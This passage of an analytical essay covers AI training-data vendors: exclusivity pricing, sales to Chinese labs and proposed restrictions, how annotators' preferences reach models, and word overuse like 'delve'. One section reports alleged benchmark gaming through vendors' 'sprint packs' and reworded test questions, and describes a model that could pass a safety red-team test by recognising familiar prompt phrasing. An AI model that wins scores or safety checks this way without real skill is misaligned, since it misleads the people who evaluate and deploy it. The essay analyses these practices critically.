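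No lab could realistically forbid a vendor to use its general skills. Confidentiality agreements in technology sometimes include a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember. A lab that wants to protect its methods should refuse such a clause, though even then it would be difficult to prove what someone remembered.

Lab A also has to discover that the vendor broke the contract, and it can't inspect Lab B's training data. It could plant a few invented details in its tasks, such as a street that doesn't exist, and check whether B's model shows signs of having been trained on them. But a vendor making a variant of the tasks would probably change the names, which would remove the evidence.

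### Why exclusivity costs four to five times as much

Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The other interviewees didn't confirm the figure, and it comes from sellers, so it is a rough guide to asking prices.

Dagher treats the premium as a sign of how much labs gain from having data that others lack. That is partly right, but the vendor could also be charging the premium to make up for lost sales. Suppose a vendor would charge $500 for a non-exclusive task and expects four or five labs to buy it. Those sales would bring in $2,000 to $2,500, so the vendor will ask for about that much to sell the task to only one lab. On this account, the ratio of the exclusive price to the non-exclusive price mainly reflects how many customers the vendor would otherwise have had.

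A lab's willingness to pay for exclusivity is better evidence. If it buys 1,000 of these tasks exclusively, it pays $1.5 million to $2 million extra, so it must think exclusivity is worth at least that much. A lab that buys the cheaper, non-exclusive version has decided it isn't. Nobody has published how often labs choose each option.

The extra cost of exclusivity is also smaller relative to what labs spend on using the tasks. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a lab uses around $2,400 of computing power per task during training. Exclusivity for a $500 task would then raise the lab's total cost from $2,900 to between $4,400 and $4,900, an increase of roughly 50% to 70%. A lab might accept this increase even for a modest advantage.

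Part of the premium may pay for something other than secrecy. An exclusive set is more likely than a non-exclusive one to be custom work aimed at failures of the customer's own model, and it may come with more help from the vendor's engineers. If the founders were comparing custom exclusive sets with ready-made non-exclusive ones, some of the price difference pays for better-targeted tasks.

The value of exclusivity also depends on how easily a rival could order an equivalent. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies for about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel. Paying $100,000 to keep a copy of a food delivery site from Google would make little sense, because Google could commission its own for $20,000. Exclusivity makes more sense for something a rival hasn't thought of or would need months to build, though even then it mostly just delays the rival.

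*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists three properties that distinguish data from most goods, and these help explain why labs might disagree about exclusivity. Data is nonrival, meaning that one lab can use it without using it up. Its value depends on context, since the same task can be too easy for one model and too hard for another. But data can become rival through contamination. If five labs train on the same questions, none of them can use those questions as a fair test, so a lab that plans to use a dataset for testing has an extra reason to pay for exclusivity.

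### Sales to Chinese labs

Most of the public argument about vendors serving competing labs concerns American vendors' sales to China. These sales are generally legal, and Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that it has Chinese customers. Forbes reported that Chinese labs accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and that AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from China. Surge's Edwin Chen had traveled to China to meet lab executives. According to Roko's Basilisk, Mercor declined to comment, AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose their customers, and none denied doing business with Chinese labs.

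ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published an investigation on November 11, 2026 that named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence was stronger for some than for others, and ChinaTalk warned that the list doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. EconoTimes describes Mercor as the most specific case. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had bought from Mercor, but didn't identify what Mercor had sold. The two reports support each other fairly well, though neither company seems to have confirmed the deal.

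Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. This often-cited figure comes from two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labeling in general and doesn't separate out spending on environments.

This estimate may be too high. If Mercor took in around $350 million in the second quarter, 2% of that would be $7 million, or $28 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million leaves over $400 million a year for everyone else. Surge might account for much of that, but only if it earned a large share of its revenue in China, and Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that the expert-data vendors earned most of their revenue from Western labs. A Chinese estimate is also much lower, even though it isn't limited to American vendors. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026;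 roughly, "The hidden world of data for large models") puts China's core budget for high-end data at between one and two billion yuan, or about $150 million to $300 million, which is less than Forbes' figure for American vendors alone. The two estimates may define the market differently, and neither is backed by documents, so it seems safest to conclude that the trade is worth at least tens of millions of dollars a year and perhaps hundreds of millions.

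How much the data helped is even less certain. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They present both the sales and their effect as beliefs, and nobody has published a comparison of either model trained with and without Surge's data. Both labs may also have improved their models by distilling American ones, since the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Dagher cites, finds that Chinese labs resort to harvesting American models' outputs. The labs' own researchers presumably contributed too. Forbes suggested a more modest benefit, that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time they would otherwise spend testing training approaches.

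Chinese labs may also buy less than headlines suggest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading ones in spring 2026. bayesiansapien (2026), a blog summarizing his account, describes their approach to training data and environments as "build-not-buy", because Lambert found the quality of China's data industry relatively poor. This may be changing. *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), Z Finance's survey of the people who run data at Chinese AI companies, reports that ByteDance has spent the past year and a half moving from internal data and basic in-house labeling to large-scale buying from suppliers around the world. The company made AI data a top-level department in August.

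Vendors disagree about whether to sell to Chinese developers. Scale AI turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its competitors kept selling. The Information reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers.

### The December 2026 dispute

In early December the founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticized Mercor over its Chinese sales. The Russian business site RB.RU, citing Forbes, covered the dispute in Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (roughly, "AI billionaires fall out over Mercor"). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, replied that Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

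Foody's 1% is half the 2% that Forbes had reported for the second quarter, but the sales themselves could have barely changed, because Mercor grew very quickly in 2026. At its October run rate of $3 billion, 1% would be $30 million a year, about the same as the estimate of $28 million for the second quarter.

The more serious accusation, in the article's headline, is that Mercor sold OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. Selling a Chinese lab new tax tasks is ordinary trade, but selling it tasks that Anthropic commissioned would be a leak and probably a breach of contract. Mercor admits to having Chinese customers but denies helping them copy American models. Its accusers compete with it for the same labs' business, and those labs would have good reason to leave Mercor if the accusation were true.

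None of the evidence from Forbes, ChinaTalk or Kourabi and Patel shows that a vendor resold one lab's data. Two labs sharing a vendor and having models with similar skills isn't enough to show this, because the vendor could have produced new material for each lab. More convincing evidence would be the same unusual mistake in both labs' rubrics, or an annotator who recognized a task she had written for another lab. Such evidence may be hard to find, because the people most likely to notice it have signed confidentiality agreements, and few of them see both labs' files.

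### The proposal to restrict these sales

Dagher proposes that the US government stop American vendors from selling training data to Chinese AI developers. Some of the claims behind this proposal are stronger than others.

The first claim is that high-quality training data is essential and scarcer than the other ingredients of AI. Dagher cites the billions that labs spend on it and the difficulty of checking its quality at scale. Auriel Wright, a former Google researcher, is quoted as telling vendors that researchers don't want broken environments because "they will make our models worse". This evidence shows that good data is valuable, but not that it is scarcer than advanced chips, which Chinese labs can't buy freely.

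Dagher also argues that China couldn't easily replace what it buys. Lambert found "almost no data industry" in China comparable to the American one, and a Z.ai cofounder has complained that the country's high-quality data is fragmented. Dagher notes that vendors use a lot of computing power to generate and check data, so Chinese labs making their own data would have to use their limited supply. But Lambert's visits also support the opposite view, since labs that build their own environments have less to lose from a ban. Chinese vendors are improving too, and a ban would send more customers to companies like UniPat, a startup less than a year old that was reportedly about to raise $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in a round led by Alibaba.

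The legal route is the most detailed part. In February 2024 President Biden signed an executive order declaring it a national security threat for countries such as China to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Justice Department then wrote rules, in place by April 2025, that ban or restrict such sales. These rules explicitly exclude data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so they don't cover most rubrics and environments. Dagher wants a new executive order that declares the supply of "AI development services" to be an emergency as well, and a new Justice Department rule with three main parts:

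- Vendors could not sell at all to Chinese AI developers on a government list.
- Before selling to any other customer, a vendor would have to find out who owns it and what the data will train. It would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.
- Openly published environments and datasets would be exempt.

The exemption is there because the emergency powers act doesn't allow presidents to regulate "informational materials", and because a ban on publishing data might violate the First Amendment. The rule would therefore apply to data sold as a service and designed to a customer's specification. This could leave a large gap, because the standardized datasets that Forbes described aren't designed to any one customer's specification, though they aren't available to the general public either. A vendor could argue that the rule doesn't cover these datasets, which are the product it can most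 cheaply sell to a Chinese lab. The rule's drafters would have to address this explicitly.

Dagher thinks the rule would be easy to enforce because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers and a few American firms hold most of the market. Whistleblowers could also collect 10% to 30% of the penalties, from a $300 million pool, and each large vendor employs tens of thousands of contractors who might report violations. It is doubtful that these contractors would help much, since annotators often don't know who the customer is. The market for environments is also less concentrated, and ChinaTalk's list already includes several small companies. Palazzolo reported in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian company, also serves Chinese developers. Appen might well pick up business that American firms had to turn away. Dagher concedes that some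 data would still reach China and compares this to chip smuggling, which hasn't ended the controls on chips.

Cai raised a different objection, telling Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source AI because only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own expert networks would survive them. He may mean that smaller American labs rely on vendors whose costs Chinese customers help to cover. That could be true of AfterQuery if Chinese customers provide a large part of its revenue, but it is hard to believe of Mercor if they provide less than 1%.

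The vendors' product is also hard to restrict because it is human expertise. An American accountant can explain depreciation to anyone, whereas a chip factory can't move abroad quickly. Roko's Basilisk points out that no democracy has had to decide which kinds of professional knowledge its citizens may sell to foreigners. Dagher's rule tries to avoid that decision by regulating vendors but not individuals. A Chinese lab could respond by hiring the accountants directly, but it would then have to do its own quality control, which is probably harder than hiring them.

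Other proposals are narrower. In 2025 Rachel Hovde of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggested that the Commerce Department's export control bureau begin by monitoring the industry. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, she warns that foreign investment in an American vendor might give competitors access to valuable data, much as Google feared when Meta invested in Scale. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, says vendors that want government contracts shouldn't help companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, according to King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026). Surge has done small jobs for the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a federal contract in July, but these contracts may be too small to change either company's behavior.

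Chinese commentators see the campaign as overreach. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) complains that American politicians can't tolerate a company earning even 2% of its revenue in China. But Chinese officials seem to agree that training data is worth protecting. According to Dagher, China's commerce ministry has reportedly begun consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limits on sending their key training data abroad.

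None of these proposals would stop leaks between American labs. Dagher's rule would not prohibit a vendor from reselling Anthropic's tasks to Google. The rule concerns where data goes, but a lab worried about reuse also needs to know where its vendor's data came from.

### Vendors that sell both tests and practice material

Reuse can lead labs to misjudge their own models if the same vendor sells them practice tasks and writes the tests. Mercor and Surge each do both.

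In September 2026 Mercor published a guide describing how specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model. Anyone can download the Qwen models, so this doesn't show that Alibaba was a customer. EconoTimes reports that the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to about 131 on a typical attempt. A gain that large on 480 tasks is very unlikely to be luck.

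It is less clear what the model learned. Because the 480 tasks were separate, the model couldn't simply have memorized their answers. But if Mercor wrote both sets, they may share patterns that real work doesn't have. For example, its experts might always put the important number in the last attachment, or its rubrics might reward a summary at the top of every memo. A model that learns these patterns will score better on Mercor's test without becoming better at the job.

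A test from an unrelated source would help to separate real improvement from familiarity with the vendor's style. Suppose a lab trains a model on a vendor's tax tasks, and the model's score on the same vendor's test rises by 11 points. If its score rises by 10 points on a test that practicing accountants wrote independently, nearly all of the improvement is real. If it rises by only 3, most of the improvement probably came from familiarity. The independent test has to be about equally hard and cover similar work, or the comparison means little.

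Some Chinese vendors reportedly go much further. Z Finance alleges in its November investigation that data companies create leaderboards and then sell labs "sprint packs" of practice material from the same source. It also alleges that they reword test questions so that labs can train on them without using the originals. Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang (2026) mention similar unconfirmed reports of labs buying questions to raise their benchmark scores in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "The ferocious AI data companies"). Neither account shows how common this is, but vendors have an incentive to do it, since a lab that does badly on a vendor's published test will want practice material, and no one is better placed than that vendor to supply it.

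UniPat shows how closely these businesses can be connected. Z Finance says it does both evaluation and synthetic data, and its reported investors include Alibaba and Tencent. If the investment goes ahead, two labs will own part of a company that helps to judge their models, and rivals will have reason to doubt the results even if its tests are unbiased.

Buyers can defend themselves by testing what a vendor's data does for a model. Huang and Wang report that labs in China have started running ablations, in which they train one version of a model with a vendor's data and one without, and compare the results. Some labs have blacklisted vendors whose data was messy. The comparison works well only if the lab uses a test the vendor had no part in, because otherwise the sprint packs will look like excellent data.

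An independent test can still be a bad one. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, was a standard test of programming ability until OpenAI stopped using it. Huang and Wang cite a check of 138 of its problems that found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Writing a good test requires the same experts and quality control as writing good practice tasks, so labs turn to the big vendors for both.

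The same problem would be more dangerous with safety tests. Suppose one vendor writes the red-team prompts used to train a model to refuse help with fraud, and later writes the test used to decide whether to release it. The model may pass because it has learned to recognize how this vendor's annotators phrase requests, but actual criminals will phrase theirs differently. A lab can reduce this risk by buying its safety tests from a vendor that supplied none of the model's safety training data, although two vendors that hire the same annotators may be less independent than they look.

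## How annotators' judgments get into a model

Sharing annotators can give two models the same values only if some of the annotators' own judgment gets into the models. How much gets in depends on how training turns thousands of individual choices into one score, and on how much the annotators were just following instructions.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether she should consult her parents before selling her condo. One answer says that the decision is hers, and another advises her to ask for their blessing first. Neither is a mistake, and annotators with different ideas about family will disagree about which is better.

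The score that a reward model gives an answer is called its reward. To connect rewards with annotators' choices, labs commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

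OpenAI used this formula for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the contractor chose. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average penalty.

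The penalty takes no account of who the annotator was. Suppose 80% of the pool picks A with probability 0.75, and the other 20% picks A with probability only 0.1. Across the whole pool, A wins this share of comparisons:

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62

The reward model gets its lowest average penalty, 0.66, by predicting 62%. If it predicted 75%, the majority's rate, the penalty would be 0.71. A prediction of 62% requires a reward gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49 in favor of A. Labels from the majority alone would give a gap of 1.10 in favor of A, and labels from the minority alone would give a gap of 2.20 in favor of B. A pool in which everyone was nearly indifferent and picked A 62% of the time would also give a gap of 0.49, so the reward doesn't show whether people disagreed.

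The minority still has some influence at this stage, since it reduced the gap from 1.10 to 0.49. It loses that influence when the lab trains the main model to earn high rewards, because A always scores higher than B. Labs restrain this training with a second penalty for drifting from the starting model, and OpenAI gave that penalty a weight of 0.02. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and training reached its mathematical optimum, the new model would favor A by e^(0.49 / 0.02), or more than 40 billion to one. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still shifts the model toward A.

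A weight of 1 would have preserved the 62–38 split, but the model would also have given many answers that are simply worse, because the same weight applies to every kind of question. With the smaller weight, the outcome is close to winner-takes-all. B's supporters would have no visible effect on the model's answer until they made up about 38% of the pool, and above that the model would switch to B.

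Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula, so it also averages over annotators. A lab could detect disagreements among annotators by asking several people to label each comparison. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this hid disagreements, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority group.

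### Guidelines, vendors and annotators

The values reflected in a label can come from the lab's guidelines, from how the vendor selects and trains annotators, or from the annotator's own judgment.

InstructGPT shows how strongly guidelines can affect annotators' judgments. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer opposite answers to the same request at different stages. The guidelines also asked for answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the model hedge too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately, though the contractors presumably had a good idea of what would happen.

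A lab's choice of annotators can also bring its own values into the model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. It tested candidates on flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and mostly chose people who agreed with its own researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers then settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Vendors now do much of this testing, so their ideas of a good answer also affect the labels. If a vendor marked blunt answers as wrong in its hidden quizzes, annotators who favored blunt answers would lose work, and every lab that bought from the vendor would get labels that favored gentler ones.

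The annotator's own judgment fills whatever gaps remain. An instruction to be kind and helpful doesn't settle whether Anna should ask her parents. Some labs leave large gaps on purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts OpenAI's approach with a 2022 project at Anthropic, which let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method described above.)

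An annotator's judgment can also change during the day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while labeling distort the labels and, through them, the reward model. One tired annotator makes little difference. But when a vendor rushes a whole team toward a deadline, as Mercor's managers reportedly did, hundreds of people may start making the same mistakes, which averaging their labels doesn't remove.

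To find out where a model's trait came from, a researcher would have to vary the guidelines, the vendor or the annotators while keeping the other two fixed. Most published experiments vary the annotators, because outside researchers can recruit people but can't see a lab's current guidelines.

### When an annotator's own values should count

Coyne argues that labs rarely say what role they want annotators to play, and distinguishes three:

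- **Extension.** The annotator applies the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with.
- **Evidence.** The annotator tells the designers something they don't know, which may be a fact or what a community thinks.
- **Authority.** The annotator helps to decide how the model should behave, as a representative of the public. The designers have reason to follow the decision even if they think it is wrong.

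An annotator's personal values are irrelevant in the extension role. In the evidence role, they matter only if the lab wants to know what people like the annotator think. They matter in their own right only in the authority role. The earlier 80–20 split therefore means different things for different questions.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a tidy answer that omits Anna's August 2027 tax deadline, and the 20% who know tax law prefer a longer answer that includes it. The majority is wrong, and adding more annotators of the same kind would make the reward model repeat their error more reliably. On factual questions, the lab should choose annotators for their expertise, treat their judgments as evidence about the facts, and ignore everyone else's preferences.

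The safety guidelines that Surge left publicly accessible allowed a joke about gay people if it wasn't insulting. Whether a joke is insulting depends largely on how people take it, so Coyne would treat annotators' reactions as evidence about community standards. If 20% of a representative pool is offended, the lab needs to know that figure. A majority vote would hide it, and so would a vendor that drops annotators who often disagree with their colleagues. The lab must still decide how much offense is too much and whether gay annotators' reactions should count for more.

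Coyne favors authority for political questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but argues that a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy, which the public should help to settle. This is Coyne's least convincing recommendation, because a representative panel could vote to withhold a plain fact. Authority seems better suited to a question such as whether a chatbot should argue for one side on abortion, where people disagree about values and no expert can settle it.

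Annotators from an ordinary vendor have little claim to authority. Coyne says that a group needs to be a random or representative sample of the public to have it, and that the lab probably also has to agree to be bound by the group's judgments. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI hadn't chosen them to represent anyone. On political questions, such annotators should apply the lab's stated policy. A lab that wants the public to decide has to recruit differently, as the makers of some public datasets do.

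Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But OpenAI's instructions to contractors did not say by whose standard answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. One contractor may have guessed what OpenAI wanted, another may have guessed what most people would think, and a third may have used personal values. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

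Coyne proposes collecting labels separately for each quality, such as accuracy, style or offensiveness, with annotators and instructions suited to each. This would cost more, and the lab would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. But it would at least prevent a preference for tidy answers from outweighing a tax deadline without anyone noticing.

### How much it matters who labels

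In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, contractors who produced training data agreed with each other about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same sources, without the screening test, and didn't use their labels for training. This group agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have made the contractors' judgments more uniform.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by new ones. This small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the groups shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same guidelines, so the experiment couldn't detect values that the whole pool shared. A lab can infer from it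 that replacing a few annotators will change little, but not what would happen if it replaced the entire pool.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the views of people in the United States to see whether feedback training changes a model's opinions. Some of the models had learned only from internet text, and others had also had feedback training. Some of the feedback-trained models leaned to the left. Annotators may have passed on their politics, but the labs' guidelines and sample answers could also have caused this.

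More recent work varies who the annotators are. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

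The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity on a 100-point scale than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Training on a group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on its emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity. The annotators' identity therefore had only a small effect on the models, even though each group was far more one-sided than any vendor's pool is likely to be.

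The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made a bigger difference. They measured how much toxicity fell compared with an untrained model:

| How the experimenters handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Used the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Used one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

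The last method did badly partly because it threw away most of the data. Lost data doesn't explain why majority voting was weak, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. If one person in three finds an answer very toxic, that rating still shifts the average on a five-point scale, but a majority vote discards it. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating changed the models by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between training on men's ratings and training on women's. Another AI model scored the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

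On less sensitive topics, the annotators' background may hardly matter. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which action was preferable in each of a large set of scenarios, giving about 23,000 judgments. People in all the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at consistent rates, though the researchers still recommend testing a wider range of cultures. If both findings hold up, a lab should worry much more about who its annotators are when it buys labels on offensive speech than when it buys labels on everyday conduct.

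### The puzzle of "delve"

Most traits that annotators might pass on to a model are hard to trace, but word choice is easy to count. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that African workers who trained the models had passed on "delve", which he wrote is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. If he is right, annotators' ordinary vocabulary entered a product used worldwide, although no guideline asked for it.

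Feedback training probably contributes to models' overuse of certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The post-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the version without post-training, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. They then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. After removing careless responses, nearly half of the total, they found that participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

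Training can magnify this tiny preference. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. With the weight of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that gap would, at the mathematical optimum, multiply the odds of the wordier abstract over the plainer one by about 120. Llama's training used a different method and settings, so this calculation only illustrates how a preference too slight to notice in any one annotator could become an obvious habit in a model.

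The evidence for Hern's explanation is much weaker. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples English from many countries, and found that they weren't especially common in any variety. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" appears roughly twice per million words in ordinary news text, so this check could easily have missed a difference. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) searched a news corpus instead. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana weren't near the top.

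Ugwuanyi's result counts against the claim about Nigeria, though Hern was writing about business English rather than news. Dialect could still be a factor, because many of InstructGPT's contractors were Asian. The experiment with 400 participants doesn't settle the question, because it included no British or American raters, who might have chosen differently.

Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. The models may have picked up a younger generation's style, since annotators tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Or annotators skimming unfamiliar text in a hurry may treat certain words as a sign of quality. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that models continuing Spanish texts used "imborrable" (indelible) 68 times, while the human originals never used it. A dialect of English can't easily explain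 that, but hurried reading could produce such habits in any language. If hurry is the cause, the overused words come mostly from the working conditions that vendors and labs set, and hiring annotators from other countries wouldn't get rid of them.

### Rubrics, automatic graders and AI feedback

Labs now rely less on preference comparisons, which changes both whose values reach the model and what happens when people disagree.

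With a rubric, one expert's judgment can replace a whole pool's. Suppose the rubric for Anna's question about her parents gives two points for telling her that the decision is hers. Every answer that recommends asking for their blessing then loses two points, whatever 20% of annotators would have said, because nobody consults them. The rubric for her tax question also depends partly on values, because tax law determines whether each statement is correct but the accountant decides how many points it earns.

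Because people can read rubrics, a reviewer who thinks a chatbot shouldn't take sides between Anna and her parents can find the line that rewards doing so and delete it. In InstructGPT's reward model, the same preference would have been spread across six billion parameters. Rubrics therefore make it easier for a lab to enforce its own policy, which suits Coyne's extension role, but they are a poor way to learn how opinions vary.

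Automatic graders leave even less room for an annotator's values. When software tests check whether a program works, no annotator has to compare programs. People still choose the tasks and decide what counts as passing. For example, an unreadable program that passes every test gets full marks unless someone adds a criterion for readability.

In AI feedback, a model rather than a person compares or grades the answers. Chalkidis describes labs moving from large human-made datasets toward model-generated data, including examples of reasoning. Coyne cites early studies in which AI rankings worked about as well as human ones on benchmarks. AI rankings are also much cheaper. In one version of AI feedback, the lab writes principles and a model applies them. Coyne regards the choice of principles as extension, because it expresses the designers' preferences. But the model's interpretation of a word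 like "harmful" draws on the text it was trained on, and possibly on earlier annotators' labels.

An AI grader can favor some people's judgments over others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) builds profiles of how models judge content and compares them with human annotators. In profiles built from three of the datasets, the models most resembled women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least resembled men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth dataset, the closest group depended on the model. Still, a lab that replaced annotators in Nairobi with one of these models might well change whose judgment it used without deciding to.

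With AI feedback, disagreement among people can also be lost earlier than it is with human labels. A grader that has learned that people prefer answer A 62% of the time may choose A every time. The reward model's training data would then show unanimous support for A, and the reward gap would keep growing instead of settling at 0.49. The lab can avoid this by recording the grader's probability instead of its verdict, provided that the probability matches how often people choose A. The lab still needs human labels to check that match.

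## Whether shared vendors make competing models alike

Experiments that change who labels a model's training data have found fairly small effects on the model. Labs that share a vendor could still end up with similar models if many small effects push in the same direction. The argument that this happens has five steps:

1. Competing labs buy from the same vendors.
2. Labs that share a vendor get labels from some of the same annotators, or at least from annotators with the same habits.
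3. These habits survive each lab's guidelines.
4. The habits change how the models behave.
5. The models therefore end up more alike than they would have been with separate vendors.

The leading labs share vendors, but nobody outside the labs knows how much of a lab's post-training depends on vendors it shares with rivals. Scale AI may have supplied only about a fifth of Google's human data before Google stopped using it.

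Labs that share a vendor may share few annotators. If a vendor has 3,000 tax accountants and randomly assigns 300 to each of two labs, only about 30 will work for both. All 3,000 may still learn the same habits from the vendor's screening tests and reviewers. Labs with different vendors may share annotators too, because people move between platforms. Labels from two vendors could therefore be almost as similar as two batches from one vendor.

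The claim that annotators' habits survive a lab's guidelines is weaker. Coyne explains that when a lab wants annotators only to extend its own judgments, it can check their work against labels its designers supplied. Annotators whose habits conflict with the lab's rules would fail these checks, so a habit can survive only in cases that neither the guidelines nor the checks cover.

There seem to be many such cases. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalyzed a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged the same pairs of model answers. On 2,885 pairs, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. In the full dataset, however, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so much of the variation is between individuals rather than groups. Two vendors that both hire accountants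 should also differ less than experts and crowd workers do.

How much the surviving habits change a model is uncertain. In Jha's data, switching from the experts' labels to the crowd's moved a model's win rate by only about two percentage points, too little to change the ranking of the six models. A lab's other labels may also outweigh a vendor's habit. Suppose a vendor supplies a fifth of the labels on one kind of question, and its annotators prefer answer A 75% of the time. If the other annotators are indifferent, A wins 55% of all comparisons, and training can turn that small lead into a strong tendency. If they prefer B 60% of the time, A wins only 47%, and the model will favor B. Shared vendors should therefore matter most where other annotators have no strong preference, as with word choice, or where one vendor is a lab's only source for a specialty.

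A shared vendor may give two models the same habit without making them much more alike overall. The labs differ in other ways, and their models might have resembled each other anyway.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

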